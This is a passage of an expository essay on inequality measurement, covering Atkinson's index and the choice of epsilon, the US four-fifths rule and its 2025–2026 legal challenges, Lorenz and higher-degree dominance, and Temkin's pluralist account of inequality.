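If α is between 0 and 1, the factor α² − α is negative, so a higher GE(α) makes the bracket smaller and Atkinson's index larger. If α is negative, the factor is positive but the exponent 1/α is negative, so Atkinson's index also rises with GE(α). At ε = 1 (α = 0), Atkinson's index equals 1 − e^(−MLD), which rises with the mean log deviation. The two indices therefore always rank distributions identically. So the parameter that the decomposability theorem left open has an ethical interpretation, at least for α below 1. An α of 1 would require an ε of zero, which means the judge is indifferent to inequality, and a higher α would require a negative ε, which means the judge welcomes it.

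The equivalent equals mean income multiplied by one minus the inequality index, so it reflects both total income and inequality. Creedy uses this to interpret changes in the index. If the index rises from 0.25 to 0.30, mean income has to rise by about 7 percent for the judge to be indifferent.

The difference between the index and the equivalent matters when a program optimizes one of them. Starting from B, a program that minimizes Atkinson's index could destroy 6 of the richest person's 10 units and leave (3, 3, 4, 4). At ε = 2 the index would fall from 0.21 to 0.02, although nobody gained anything. A program that maximizes the equally distributed equivalent would reject this change, because it lowers the equivalent from 3.93 to 3.43.

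### What epsilon means

Few people have an opinion about whether ε should be 1 or 2, so Atkinson proposed a thought experiment. A judge can carry money from a richer person to a poorer one, but only in a leaky bucket. The judge's ε determines how much can leak before the transfer stops being worthwhile.

In Atkinson's function, an extra dollar for someone with income x has a weight proportional to x^(−ε). If the donor has twice the recipient's income, a dollar the donor loses counts 2^(−ε) times as much as a dollar the recipient gains. A small transfer is then worth making if at least that fraction of it reaches the recipient, which is half when ε is 1 and a quarter when ε is 2.

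| ε | Fraction that must arrive, donor twice as rich | Fraction that must arrive, donor ten times as rich | Equivalent of A | Equivalent of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 4.84 | 4.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 4.56 | 4.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.98 | 4.36 |
| 1.3 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 3.59 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 2.71 | 3.93 |

A person's answers for different income gaps may not fit a single ε. Setting ε = 2 means accepting the loss of three quarters of a transfer when the donor is twice as rich as the recipient, and also taking a dollar from someone with ten times the recipient's income when only one cent arrives. Someone who would accept the first may hesitate at the second.

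### Who sets epsilon, and how

The United Nations Development Programme sets the inequality-aversion parameter ε to 1 in its inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, which reduces a country's average health, education and income according to how unequally people share each of them. At this value, a single zero makes the equally distributed equivalent zero. Many adults never went to school, so the programme adds one year to everyone's schooling before calculating the inequality. For two people with 1 and 9 years of schooling, this lowers measured inequality from 0.40 to 0.25, about as much as cutting ε to 0.63 would, but readers who look only at the announced ε will miss it.

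The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, recommended a value of 1.3 for the parameter that weights costs and benefits to households by income. At that value, an extra pound for a household on half the median income counts as much as £2.46 for a household on the median. The same edition used a value of 1 for what is formally the same parameter in discounting the future, where a pound counts for less partly because later generations will probably be richer. In the United States, the White House budget office recommended 1.4 for income weights in 2023, and President Trump ordered that guidance revoked in January 2025.

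The Treasury's 1.3 comes from research on happiness. In 2008, Richard Layard and two colleagues used surveys from many countries to estimate how quickly the effect of extra income on reported happiness shrinks as income rises, and got 1.26. Expert opinion varies much more widely. When Moritz Drupp and colleagues asked experts on discounting for their preferred value, in a survey published in 2018, the answers ranged from 0 to 5, with a median of 1 and a mean of 1.35. If the donor is ten times as rich as the recipient, someone who chooses 0 would accept a transfer only if all of it arrived, while someone who chooses 5 would accept it if just a hundred-thousandth did.

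Some of the variation arises because people estimate different things. Happiness surveys measure how much less an extra pound adds to the happiness of someone who is already rich. That settles ε only for a utilitarian, who wants the most total happiness. Someone who thinks that benefits to badly off people matter more, even when the gain in happiness is the same, should choose a higher ε. Aaberge and colleagues note that Atkinson's framework is not inherently utilitarian, so it permits either reading. An official who cites an estimate from happiness data has therefore also taken a moral position, though the estimate can make that position look like an empirical finding.

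### Does an open parameter help?

Using a parameter still leaves a choice to make, of one number instead of a formula. Defenders of Atkinson's approach can accept this, because they claim that people can see the number, argue about it, and vary it to find out whether their disagreement changes the ranking. B has the higher equivalent in every row of the table, and A overtakes it only when ε is below about 0.03. At that value the judge would refuse a transfer from someone twice as rich if much more than 2 percent of it was lost on the way. Two officials who disagree about whether ε should be 0.5 or 2 can therefore agree on B. But Creedy reports that when Atkinson compared a number of countries, their ranking varied substantially as he raised ε.

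A more serious problem is that a visible number can draw attention away from the formula around it. The Gini coefficient ranks A as less unequal than B, and its rank-weighted equivalents are 3.88 for A and 3.63 for B. Someone who agrees with that ranking can't express it by choosing a sensible ε, because they think weights should depend on ranks, while Atkinson's formula makes them depend on incomes. Nor does any value of ε make inequality grow when all incomes double. A government that consulted the public only on ε would already have settled both questions by choosing the formula.

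The public also has to take an interest. Creedy complains that, fifty years after Atkinson's paper, the Atkinson index remains largely confined to specialist literature, while the Gini coefficient dominates public debate with virtually no mention of its value judgements. He adds that even professional economists still report results for completely inappropriate values of ε. He suggests explaining the index in terms of two people dividing a cake. At ε = 0.5, an index of 0.25 means that one of them takes 93 percent.

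### The four-fifths rule

The US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures use a simpler kind of stipulation, a fixed threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other agencies, which adopted the guidelines (EEOC, 1978), generally regard a selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

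Nobody derived the four-fifths figure from axioms. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to California guidance of 1972 and could find no official justification for it. According to an anecdotal account they quote, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70 percent and people who wanted 90. It also spared officials from running statistical tests, which few of them could do at the time. When the federal agencies adopted the rule, they called it a rule of thumb for directing attention to serious discrepancies, not a legal definition.

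The guidelines leave room for judgement. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger one may not count if the numbers are small, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants atypical. Even when the disparity is clear, the employer can still defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business.

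As with ε, the published number is only part of the choice. The agencies also chose to compare selection rates rather than rejection rates, and to use their ratio rather than their difference. If 98 percent of men and 80 percent of women pass a test, the ratio is 0.82 and the rule does not flag the test, even though women fail ten times as often as men. If 2 percent of men and 1.5 percent of women pass, the ratio is 0.75 and the rule flags the test, even though the pass rates differ by only half a percentage point.

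Computer scientists have since turned the rule into a fairness metric called "disparate impact" and built it into popular software toolkits. Watkins and Chen object that the metric omits the exceptions and the rest of the legal inquiry. The metric also can't flag a process that disadvantages the majority, because it compares a minority with the majority instead of comparing each group with whichever group has the highest rate, as the guidelines do.

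Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule* that the legal test is applied after a practice has had its effects, whereas developers use the metric in advance as an objective for their models, which raises new concerns about incentives and gaming. In the example with 50 men and 30 women, an employer could satisfy the rule by rejecting 13 more men and hiring no more women, since 30/37 is 0.81. Minimizing Atkinson's index has the same defect when a program can reduce inequality by destroying income.

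### The rule's legal standing in 2025 and 2026

The rule has lost much of its official support. In 2025 President Trump directed the government to reconsider investigations based on disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026) reports. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office argues that the guidelines push employers into making decisions by race because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent. The federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, effective July 31, a change with limited practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis'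 *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged in its June opinion that the guidelines were still in effect. Before the EEOC had issued a final rule, the National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Other agencies could go on applying their own versions of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, opposes the wider campaign in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that disparate-impact law is one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable when they use AI to screen applicants.

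Publishing the number exposed it to challenge, as defenders of stipulation would hope, but the dispute is mostly about whether there should be liability for effects alone. The Justice Department's objection to such liability would apply equally to a threshold of 70 or 90 percent, and Burrows defends the principle without relying on any particular figure.

If the guidelines were rescinded, the statute would still require a plaintiff to show that a practice causes a disparate impact. Courts already give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, but those tests also have a conventional threshold, usually 5 percent. Their results also depend heavily on the number of applicants. If an automated screen passes 50 percent of 100,000 men and 49 percent of 100,000 women, the difference is highly significant, although the ratio of the two rates is 0.98. But if an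 employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the difference is not significant, although the ratio is 0.6.

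## Ranking only where every acceptable formula agrees

Two officials who disagree about ε can still agree that B = (3, 3, 4, 10) is better than A = (1, 6, 6, 7), and if these are the only options, they don't need to settle their disagreement. The dominance view generalizes this by ranking one distribution above another when every acceptable formula does so, and otherwise leaving the pair unranked.

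The economist Amartya Sen proposed a general method of this kind in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). It starts with a set of indices that each have some claim to be taken seriously, and keeps only the rankings they all share. If the set contains just the Gini coefficient and the squared coefficient of variation, A is less unequal than B, and C = (3, 5, 5, 7) is less unequal than either. If we add the mean log deviation, A and B can no longer be ranked, but C is still less unequal than both. The shared rankings can't form a cycle, because if every index puts x below y and y below z, every index also puts x below z.

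People who want a complete ranking might prefer to merge the experts' rankings into a compromise. Le Breton (1991), in *Stochastic Orders in Welfare Economics*, reports a theorem, proved with Alain Trannoy, that rules out the most obvious way of doing this. Suppose each expert has a complete and continuous ranking that respects the principle of transfers. A rule for merging them should produce another ranking of the same kind and put x below y whenever all the experts do. Its ranking of each pair should depend only on how the experts rank that pair, and it shouldn't always follow the same expert. No rule meets all these conditions, which are adapted from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. Averaging the experts' index values breaks the condition about pairs, because squaring one expert's index can change the ranking by average even though that expert's own ranking stays the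 same. Sen's method avoids the conflict by allowing the ranking to be incomplete.

### One graph for infinitely many indices

A small set of indices ranks many pairs of distributions, but critics can object that it leaves out a good index. One can avoid this objection by admitting every index that satisfies the four basic axioms. There are infinitely many of these, so nobody could calculate them all, but the Lorenz curve makes that unnecessary. One distribution is less unequal than another on all of them exactly when it Lorenz-dominates the other, meaning that its Lorenz curve is nowhere below the other curve and somewhere above it.

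The reason is a theorem about distributions with the same mean. For two such distributions x and y among the same number of people, these three claims are equivalent:

1. We can get from y to x by a finite number of transfers from richer to poorer people, none of them larger than the gap between the two people.
2. The Lorenz curve of x is nowhere below that of y.
3. Σᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ u(yᵢ) for every concave function u.

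The third claim is that all inequality-averse judges of Atkinson's kind rank x at least as high as y, however much their functions u differ.

G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya published the underlying result in 1934. Le Breton credits Serge-Christophe Kolm with first seeing its use in welfare economics, in work from 1967 and 1969. Atkinson made the same connection independently in 1970. Aaberge and colleagues (2017) recall that he learned of Kolm's paper only after a journal had accepted his own. In 1973, Partha Dasgupta, Sen and David Starrett rediscovered the link between Lorenz curves and transfers and showed that the welfare function doesn't have to be a sum. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) call Atkinson's result surprising because economists had mostly treated the Lorenz curve as a description of inequality with no ethical content.

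The theorem also has a counterpart in the theory of risk, where the incomes become the possible outcomes of a gamble and the judges become risk-averse people choosing between gambles. Gajdos and Weymark (2012) point out in *Introduction to inequality and risk* that Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz published that version in the same journal issue as Atkinson's paper.

The proof goes round in a circle, from transfers to judges, from judges to curves, and from curves back to transfers.

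Because u is concave, giving money from a richer person to a poorer one raises the recipient's u by at least as much as it lowers the donor's, so the sum never falls.

Suppose one judge counts each person's income only up to a cap z, so that u(t) is the smaller of t and z. This function is concave, so the judge is among those who must rank x at least as high as y. Let z be the income of the kth poorest person in y. The judge's total for y is then the combined income of the k poorest people in y plus z for each of the others. The total for x is at most the combined income of the k poorest people in x plus z for each of the others, because nobody counts for more than their income or more than z. The k poorest people in x must therefore have at least as much between them as the k poorest in y. This holds for every k, so the Lorenz curve of x is nowhere lower than that of y.

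**From curves to transfers.** To turn y into x, we line up both distributions from poorest to richest. We find the first position where y has more than x, then the nearest earlier position where y has less. Such a position must exist, because otherwise the poorest people in y would have more in total than those in x. We move money from the richer position to the poorer one until one of them matches x, then repeat. Each transfer makes at least one more position match, so n − 1 transfers are always enough. For example, to turn B into C, the richest person gives 1 to the third person, making (3, 3, 5, 9), and then 2 to the second, making (3, 5, 5, 7).

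Any index that satisfies anonymity and the principle of transfers therefore falls at each step, so it must rate C as less unequal than B. This includes the Gini coefficient, even though its welfare function weights people by rank. As Schwartz and Winship explain in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, the population principle extends the comparison to populations of different sizes, since we can copy each population until the sizes match, and scale invariance extends it to distributions with different means.

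The curves of A and B cross, so some of these judges prefer A and others prefer B. A judge who counts incomes up to 3 values A at 10 and B at 12, while a judge who counts them up to 6 values A at 19 and B at 16.

Atkinson showed that whenever two Lorenz curves cross, we can find two indices that satisfy the axioms but rank the pair in opposite ways. We can construct such indices by measuring how far the Lorenz curve lies below the diagonal at different fractions p of the population. For A and B, this distance is 0.20 and 0.10 at p = 1/4, but 0.10 and 0.25 at p = 3/4. The distance alone ignores some transfers, but adding a hundredth of the Gini coefficient fixes that without changing either ranking. So Lorenz dominance gives exactly the rankings on which all indices that satisfy the axioms agree.

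### When total income differs

The Lorenz curve does not depend on the size of the total. Destroying 6 of the richest person's 10 units in B gives (3, 3, 4, 4), which Lorenz-dominates B, so a program that pursued Lorenz dominance would have the same defect as one that minimizes Atkinson's index.

The generalized Lorenz curve, which Anthony Shorrocks analysed in 1983, avoids this by multiplying the Lorenz curve by mean income. Its height at p is the total income of the poorest fraction p, divided by the size of the whole population. For B, the heights are 0.75, 1.5, 2.5 and 5, and for (3, 3, 4, 4) they are 0.75, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so B dominates. Shorrocks proved that one generalized curve is nowhere below another exactly when every judge whose u is increasing and concave ranks the first distribution at least as high as the second.

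The American figures for 1974 and 2004 that Cowell uses show how differently the two criteria can rank the same pair of distributions. The table below is calculated from the average household income he gives for each fifth of the distribution, in 2004 dollars.

| Poorest | Lorenz curve, 1974 | Lorenz curve, 2004 | Generalized curve, 1974 | Generalized curve, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3% | 3.4% | $1,865 | $2,053 |
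| 40% | 14.8% | 12.1% | $6,500 | $7,301 |
| 60% | 31.8% | 26.8% | $13,971 | $16,192 |
| 80% | 56.4% | 49.9% | $24,759 | $30,209 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | $43,875 | $60,528 |

The Lorenz curve for 1974 lies above the curve for 2004 throughout, so inequality rose by every index that satisfies the four axioms. But the generalized Lorenz curve is higher throughout for 2004, so every welfare function in Shorrocks's class ranks 2004 above 1974.

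Lorenz dominance guarantees that the indices will move in the same direction, but they can move by different amounts. In Cowell's calculations the Gini coefficient rose 18 percent, from 0.395 to 0.466, while the mean log deviation rose 54 percent, from 0.352 to 0.542. Someone who needs to know whether inequality rose a little or a lot still has to choose an index.

The preference for 2004 also has little to do with inequality aversion. Incomes were higher in 2004 at every point of the distribution that Cowell reports, from the 10th percentile to the 95th. Someone indifferent to inequality would therefore prefer 2004 too, as long as they count more income as better. People who think a widening gap can make a society worse even when the poor gain a little would reject that condition, and Shorrocks's theorem is no argument against their view.

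### How often the curves cross

The dominance criterion cannot rank two distributions when their Lorenz curves cross, which happens often. Schwartz and Winship checked this with income data for twelve countries around 1950, which Simon Kuznets had collected and Atkinson had also used in his 1970 paper. The curves crossed for 50 of the 66 pairs of countries, so the criterion ranked only 16. Schwartz and Winship say that in their experience these data are not unusual. Beach (2022), in *Better Off or More Apart*, likewise says that Lorenz curves often, and perhaps typically, cross when economists compare them.

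The best defence of leaving three quarters of the pairs unranked is that the answer for these pairs depends on a value judgement. In Kuznets's data, for example, the poorest fifth had 7.8 percent of income in India and only 3.2 percent in Sweden, but the richest twentieth had 33.5 percent in India and 20.1 percent in Sweden. By Atkinson's index, India is more unequal at ε = 0.5 (0.188 against 0.156), but Sweden is more unequal at ε = 2 (0.540 against 0.397). A statistician who published only one of these comparisons would hide that a reader who chose the other ε should reach the opposite conclusion.

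The defence works less well for Britain and the United States. Britain's curve is higher at every recorded point up to the 90th percentile, and the curves cross only because the richest twentieth had 20.9 percent of income in Britain and 20.4 percent in the United States. The Gini coefficient, the coefficient of variation, and Atkinson's index at ε = 0.5, 1 and 2 all rate Britain as less unequal. Only an index that depends almost entirely on the highest incomes, such as a generalized entropy index with a high enough α, would reverse the ranking. Because that index satisfies the axioms, Lorenz dominance leaves the pair unranked, even if nobody would want to use the index. Sen's method with a shorter list of indices would rank the pair, but someone would have to defend the list. Buhong Zheng's "almost Lorenz dominance", introduced in 2018, allows small crossings, but someone has to decide how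 small they must be.

Some crossings may be due only to sampling error. *Tails of Lorenz curves* notes that many sample curves cross in the tails, where there are too few observations for the usual statistical methods, and proposes a test designed for them. In Beach's simpler procedure, the analyst first tests whether the two curves differ at all, and then tests the difference at each of, say, nine points. One curve dominates if at least one difference is significant in its favour and none is significant against it. A crossing within the margin of error therefore does not prevent a ranking. The result depends on the significance level and the number of points, but these choices concern the quality of the evidence, not how much the rich or the poor should count.

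Dominance ranks a larger share of pairs when a country is compared with itself over time. Aaberge and Mogstad (2010), in *Robust Inequality Comparisons*, used tax registers covering all Norwegian men aged 20 to 65 from 1967 to 2005, and compared the years 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2005. Lorenz dominance ranks six of the ten pairs of years for earnings and five for total income. On either measure, 1970 was more equal than 2000 or 2005. They left out the poorest and richest 1 percent in each year so that measurement error and noise would not make the Lorenz curves cross. This probably allowed more pairs to be ranked, but it also removed the people whose incomes matter most to some of the judges whose agreement the test requires.

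### Adding an axiom about where transfers matter

An analyst who wants to rank more pairs can shrink the set of acceptable indices by adding an axiom such as transfer sensitivity, which gives more weight to transfers at lower incomes. Suppose incomes of (2, 6, 10, 12) become (3, 5, 9, 13). The second person has given 1 to the poorest, which reduces inequality, but the third has given 1 to the richest, which increases it, and the Lorenz curves cross. The transfer at the bottom moves 1 across a gap of 4. Reversing the transfer at the top would do the same at higher incomes, so transfer sensitivity gives more weight to the one at the bottom, and inequality falls overall. James Foster and Shorrocks showed in 1987 that repeated changes of this sort, together with ordinary transfers, account for all the additional rankings the axiom provides.

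They also found a quick test for two distributions with the same mean whose curves cross once. The distribution whose curve is higher at the bottom is less unequal on every transfer-sensitive index if and only if its coefficient of variation is no larger than the other's. B's curve is higher at the bottom, but so is its coefficient of variation, so A and B remain unranked.

There is another set of criteria for people who think that weights should depend on rank, as in the Gini coefficient. Aaberge and Mogstad call ordinary Lorenz dominance the first degree, and define two ways of going further:

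- **Upward dominance** of the second degree compares the areas under the two curves from the bottom up to each point. A lead among the poor can then make up for a deficit further along. It corresponds to the view that a transfer between people a fixed number of ranks apart matters more when it takes place lower down.
- **Downward dominance** of the second degree compares the areas from the top down to each point, and corresponds to the view that such transfers matter more higher up.

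Each further degree accumulates the areas again, which emphasizes the chosen end of the distribution more. Both kinds of dominance keep every ranking that ordinary Lorenz dominance gives.

In most practical cases the curves cross once, according to *Weak orderings for intersecting Lorenz curves*, and the Gini coefficient then decides second-degree dominance. The distribution with the lower Gini coefficient dominates upward if its curve is higher at the bottom, and downward if its curve is higher at the top. A has the lower coefficient and its curve is higher at the top, so A dominates B downward. Second-degree upward dominance doesn't rank the pair, but third-degree upward dominance ranks B above A. Two people who accept all four basic axioms can therefore reach opposite rankings of A and B by adding different principles about where transfers matter. All the indices each person accepts will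 agree with that person's ranking.

The same thing happens in the Norwegian data, where second-degree downward dominance ranks earnings in 1980 as more equal than in 1970. Upward dominance ranks 1970 as more equal, but only at the 22nd degree or beyond. The corresponding index gives the man at the 30th percentile 1,640 times the weight of the man in the middle, whereas the Gini coefficient gives him 1.4 times. Few people would accept such extreme weights, so in practice the upward criterion gives little reason to prefer 1970. The required degree is itself useful, because it shows how extreme readers' views would have to be to support a ranking.

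Upward dominance already ranks Norwegian earnings as more equal in 1970 than in 1990 at the second degree, while downward dominance gives the opposite ranking at the seventh. To say whether earnings became more equal over those twenty years, a reader has to decide which end of the distribution matters more.

*A Theory for Ranking Distribution Functions* (Aaberge, Havnes and Mogstad, 2014) applies similar criteria to British household incomes in fourteen years between 1994 and 2010, this time taking account of the mean. Generalized Lorenz dominance ranks 45 of the 91 pairs of years. Going one degree further upward ranks almost no additional pairs, but going one degree further downward ranks all but one of the remaining pairs. On that criterion, welfare rose steadily until 2007, and the recession then brought it back to its 2000 level.

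This nearly complete ranking is less impressive than it looks. As the degree increases, the upward criterion comes to depend only on the poorest person's income, and the downward criterion only on mean income. The downward criterion may therefore rank so many years partly because it is close to comparing means, which can rank almost anything. Someone who cares most about the poor would have no reason to accept it, and would still be unable to rank about half the pairs.

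### Who has to agree

Lorenz dominance is an unambiguous ranking only for people who accept the four basic axioms. Suppose incomes of (2, 8) grow to (5, 15). The poorer person's share rises from 20 to 25 percent, so the new distribution Lorenz-dominates the old one, and every index that satisfies those axioms falls. But the gap between the two people has grown from 6 to 10. Anyone who accepts translation invariance in place of scale invariance will conclude that inequality has risen, and the variance and Kolm's index both rise. These people can have their own dominance criterion, based on how far incomes lie from the mean in absolute terms. The agreement of all scale-invariant indices isn't evidence against their view, because they reject every index in that group.

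Some subjects need a different family of indices. In surveys of life satisfaction, people choose a number on a scale, and only the order of the numbers has a clear meaning. Nobody can transfer a point of satisfaction to another person, and we don't know whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, so the principle of transfers doesn't clearly apply. In *Inequality Comparisons with Ordinal Data*, Jenkins (2019) uses a family of indices that Cowell and Flachaire designed for such data, and shows that these indices also agree on a ranking if and only if suitably defined generalized Lorenz curves don't cross. Among six countries, he finds a substantial number of unanimous rankings. We can therefore apply dominance to many families of indices, but somebody has to choose the family first.

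Even the principle of transfers is open to question. *Measuring Inequality Without the Pigou–Dalton Condition* (Chateauneuf and Moyes, 2005) replaces Lorenz dominance with stricter orderings, under which fewer changes count as reductions in inequality. Under one of them, a change counts only if no gap between neighbours in the income ranking widens. The gaps are 5, 0 and 1 in A = (1, 6, 6, 7), and 2, 0 and 2 in C = (3, 5, 5, 7). The two middle people gave money to the poorest, but this left them further behind the richest. Someone who objects to every such gap could therefore refuse to call C less unequal than A, although every index that satisfies the four basic axioms ranks C as less unequal.

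## Denying that any single formula captures the value

Someone who refuses to call C less unequal than A could still write down their own ordering. Pluralists about inequality go further, because they think that several different things make inequality bad and that these can conflict even in one careful person's judgement, so no single formula can represent them all. The philosopher Larry Temkin developed a detailed account of this kind in a 1986 article and a 1993 book, both called *Inequality*.

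In *Inequality: A Complex, Individualistic, and Comparative Notion*, Temkin (2001) starts from the view that it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Anyone in that position has a complaint, in the sense that their situation is unfair. In *Complaints and inequality*, Cowell and Ebert (2004) turn part of this account into mathematics and stress that a person can have a complaint without feeling or voicing it. Someone who could have been as well off as others but freely chose a life of crime may have no complaint about being in prison. An index calculated from incomes alone can therefore at best measure inequality among equally deserving people.

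### Who has a complaint, and how large it is

Temkin considers three comparisons people might make. They might compare themselves with the average, which is what everyone would have if the total were shared equally; with the best-off person, the only one with nothing to complain about; or with everyone better off than they are, adding up the gaps.

In A = (1, 6, 6, 7) the mean is 5. If the right comparison is with the average, only the poorest person has a complaint, of size 4. If it is with the best-off person, the poorest person has a complaint of 6 and the middle two have complaints of 1 each. If it is with everyone better off, the poorest person's complaint is 5 + 5 + 6 = 16, and the middle two again have complaints of 1 each.

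We could judge the whole distribution by its largest complaint, by the sum of all complaints, or by a sum that gives large complaints extra weight. Using each of these with each of the three comparisons gives nine methods. McKerlie (1995), in *Larry S. Temkin Inequality*, a critical notice of the book, counts these as nine of Temkin's twelve "aspects" of inequality. The other three don't use complaints. The table applies the nine methods to A, B = (3, 3, 4, 10) and C = (3, 5, 5, 7), squaring complaints to give large ones extra weight.

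| Comparison with | Largest complaint (A, B, C) | Sum (A, B, C) | Sum of squares (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | 4, 2, 2 | 4, 5, 2 | 16, 9, 4 |
| The best-off person | 6, 7, 4 | 8, 20, 8 | 38, 134, 24 |
| Everyone better off | 16, 8, 8 | 18, 22, 12 | 258, 164, 72 |

Four of the nine methods rank A as worse than B, and the other five rank B as worse. Six of the nine break the principle of transfers, because they give the same result after some transfers from a richer to a poorer person. For example, the gaps below the best-off person still add up to 8 after the transfers that turn A into C. After the transfers that turn B into C, the largest complaint is still 2 when measured against the average and 8 when measured against everyone better off.

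Temkin rejects other basic axioms. He thinks copying a population makes its inequality worse, because more people then have a complaint. He also rejects translation invariance, since a gap of 1,000 seems worse between people at 1,000 and 2,000 than between people at 1,000,000 and 1,001,000. But he thinks scale invariance discounts gaps at higher levels too much, because it makes a gap of 900 for someone at level 100 only as bad as a gap of 9 for someone at level 1. McKerlie objects that Temkin never explains why the ratio between two people should matter more than the absolute gap.

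### A thousand people at two levels

Temkin's main example is a sequence of imaginary worlds. Suppose each has 1,000 equally deserving people, and each person has either 4 units or 1. In the first world, one person has 1 unit. In each later world, one more person has 1 unit, until in the last world 999 people have 1 and one has 4. Temkin finds plausible reasons for three different judgements about how inequality changes across the sequence.

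The inequality may seem to get better and better as more people are badly off. When only one person is badly off, the others could put things right by giving up almost nothing, so the inequality seems pointless. That person also bears the whole burden of it, as if singled out. In the last world, each badly off person is as well off as almost everyone else. Temkin suspects that this way of thinking helps explain why many people took so long to recognize discrimination against women, which affected half the population.

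Inequality may also seem to get worse and then better across the worlds. The first and last are each one person away from perfect equality, while in the middle world 500 people are worse off than the other 500.

Or inequality may seem to get steadily worse, because the gap stays the same while more people are on the lower side of it. When Temkin asks audiences for the worst periods of inequality in history, one of the most common answers is medieval Europe, which they picture as a few nobles living in luxury and a mass of peasants.

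These judgements follow from different ways of counting complaints. If m people are worse off, the nine methods give these results:

| Comparison with | Size of each complaint | Largest complaint | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average | 3(1000 − m)/1000 | falls throughout | highest at m = 500 | highest at m = 333 |
| The best-off person | 3 | never changes | rises throughout | rises throughout |
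| Everyone better off | 3(1000 − m) | falls throughout | highest at m = 500 | highest at m = 333 |

The Gini coefficient matches only the judgement that inequality gets worse and then better. Let p be the share of people who are worse off, and H and L the two income levels. Two people drawn at random differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the gap is then H − L. Dividing the average gap by twice the mean gives

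G = p(1 − p)(H − L) / mean

With incomes of 4 and 1, this is 0.0007 in the first world, 0.300 when 500 people are worse off, and 0.003 in the last world. Apart from the division by the mean, the formula is the sum of complaints against everyone better off, which peaks when 500 people are worse off. Dividing by the mean moves the peak to 667 people, where the formula gives 0.333, because the mean falls as more people become poor. *Gini, Deprivation and Complaints* (2006) examines the link between the formula and complaints in detail.

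Other familiar indices also rise and then fall. The mean log deviation peaks at 612 people, the Theil index at 717 and the coefficient of variation at 800. The generalized entropy family can reproduce the other two judgements, but only at absurd values of α. It gives "better and better" when α is below about −920 and "worse and worse" when α is above about 230.

Lorenz dominance ranks none of the 498,501 pairs of worlds in the sequence, because any two of the 999 Lorenz curves cross. A world with fewer poor people has a higher mean, so each poor person has a smaller share of the total and the curve starts lower. Each rich person also has a smaller share, so the curve is higher near the top.

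The choice between the three judgements can matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a program starts from the last world and can raise people from 1 to 4, one at a time, without making anyone else worse off. Raising the first person doubles the Gini coefficient from 0.003 to 0.006, and it keeps rising until only 667 people are left at the bottom. Temkin calls a similar implication of his own view dismaying, because the real world looks more like the last world than the middle one. He concludes that helping some of the poor and leaving most behind might make inequality worse, but he would still help them because equality is only one ideal among several.

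### Whether the conflict is really about inequality

McKerlie points out that complaint methods depart from "worse, then better" only when they use either the largest complaint or the best-off person. He also doubts that our hesitation over hard cases shows that several ideas conflict. Some increases in inequality may just be harder to see than others. People also hesitate over which of two irregular fields is larger, but they don't conclude from this that there are several kinds of area.

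This works well against hesitation, but less well against someone who confidently gives opposite answers for different reasons. Other values may better explain those answers. The mean falls from almost 4 to about 1 along the sequence, so people who find the last world worst may be reacting to poverty. Temkin admits that such factors may influence what his audiences say about medieval Europe. We could test this by keeping the mean at 5 and the gap at 3 in every world. The last world would then have 999 people with 4.997 each and one with 7.997. If hardly anyone still thought that world the most unequal, pluralists would lose much of their evidence for "worse and worse".

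Another way to remove the conflict is to separate how large an inequality is from how bad it is. *The size of inequality and its badness* argues that the size of the inequality between two people depends only on their two levels of welfare, while its badness may also depend on other things. Someone could then say that medieval Europe had a small amount of inequality that was very bad. Temkin draws the same distinction, but his aspects are about badness, so the conflict remains for him. It also remains for anyone designing an objective, because they have to decide how bad each inequality is.

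### Describing and judging at the same time

Sen argued in *On Economic Inequality* that inequality is partly a descriptive idea and partly an evaluative one. Atkinson's index shows the problem with treating it as purely evaluative. For a judge with zero inequality aversion, the index for the incomes (1, 9) is zero, even though the incomes are unequal. A purely descriptive approach fails too, because there are many ways to describe how spread out incomes are, and we choose among them partly by asking which differences matter.

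Sen concluded that different aspects of inequality may give conflicting rankings, so we shouldn't expect a complete one. The standard indices all produce a complete ranking anyway, and he thought this was why each gives absurd results in some cases. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) he separated two reasons for leaving a ranking incomplete. The first is practical, since we may want to use the part that is already clear without waiting for the rest. The second is that the idea of inequality may itself be ambiguous, and an accurate account would then have to preserve the ambiguity. Gilardone argues that Sen's later work on justice should change how we see such gaps, because a theory meant to compare societies rather than describe a perfect one can leave some comparisons open without being unfinished.

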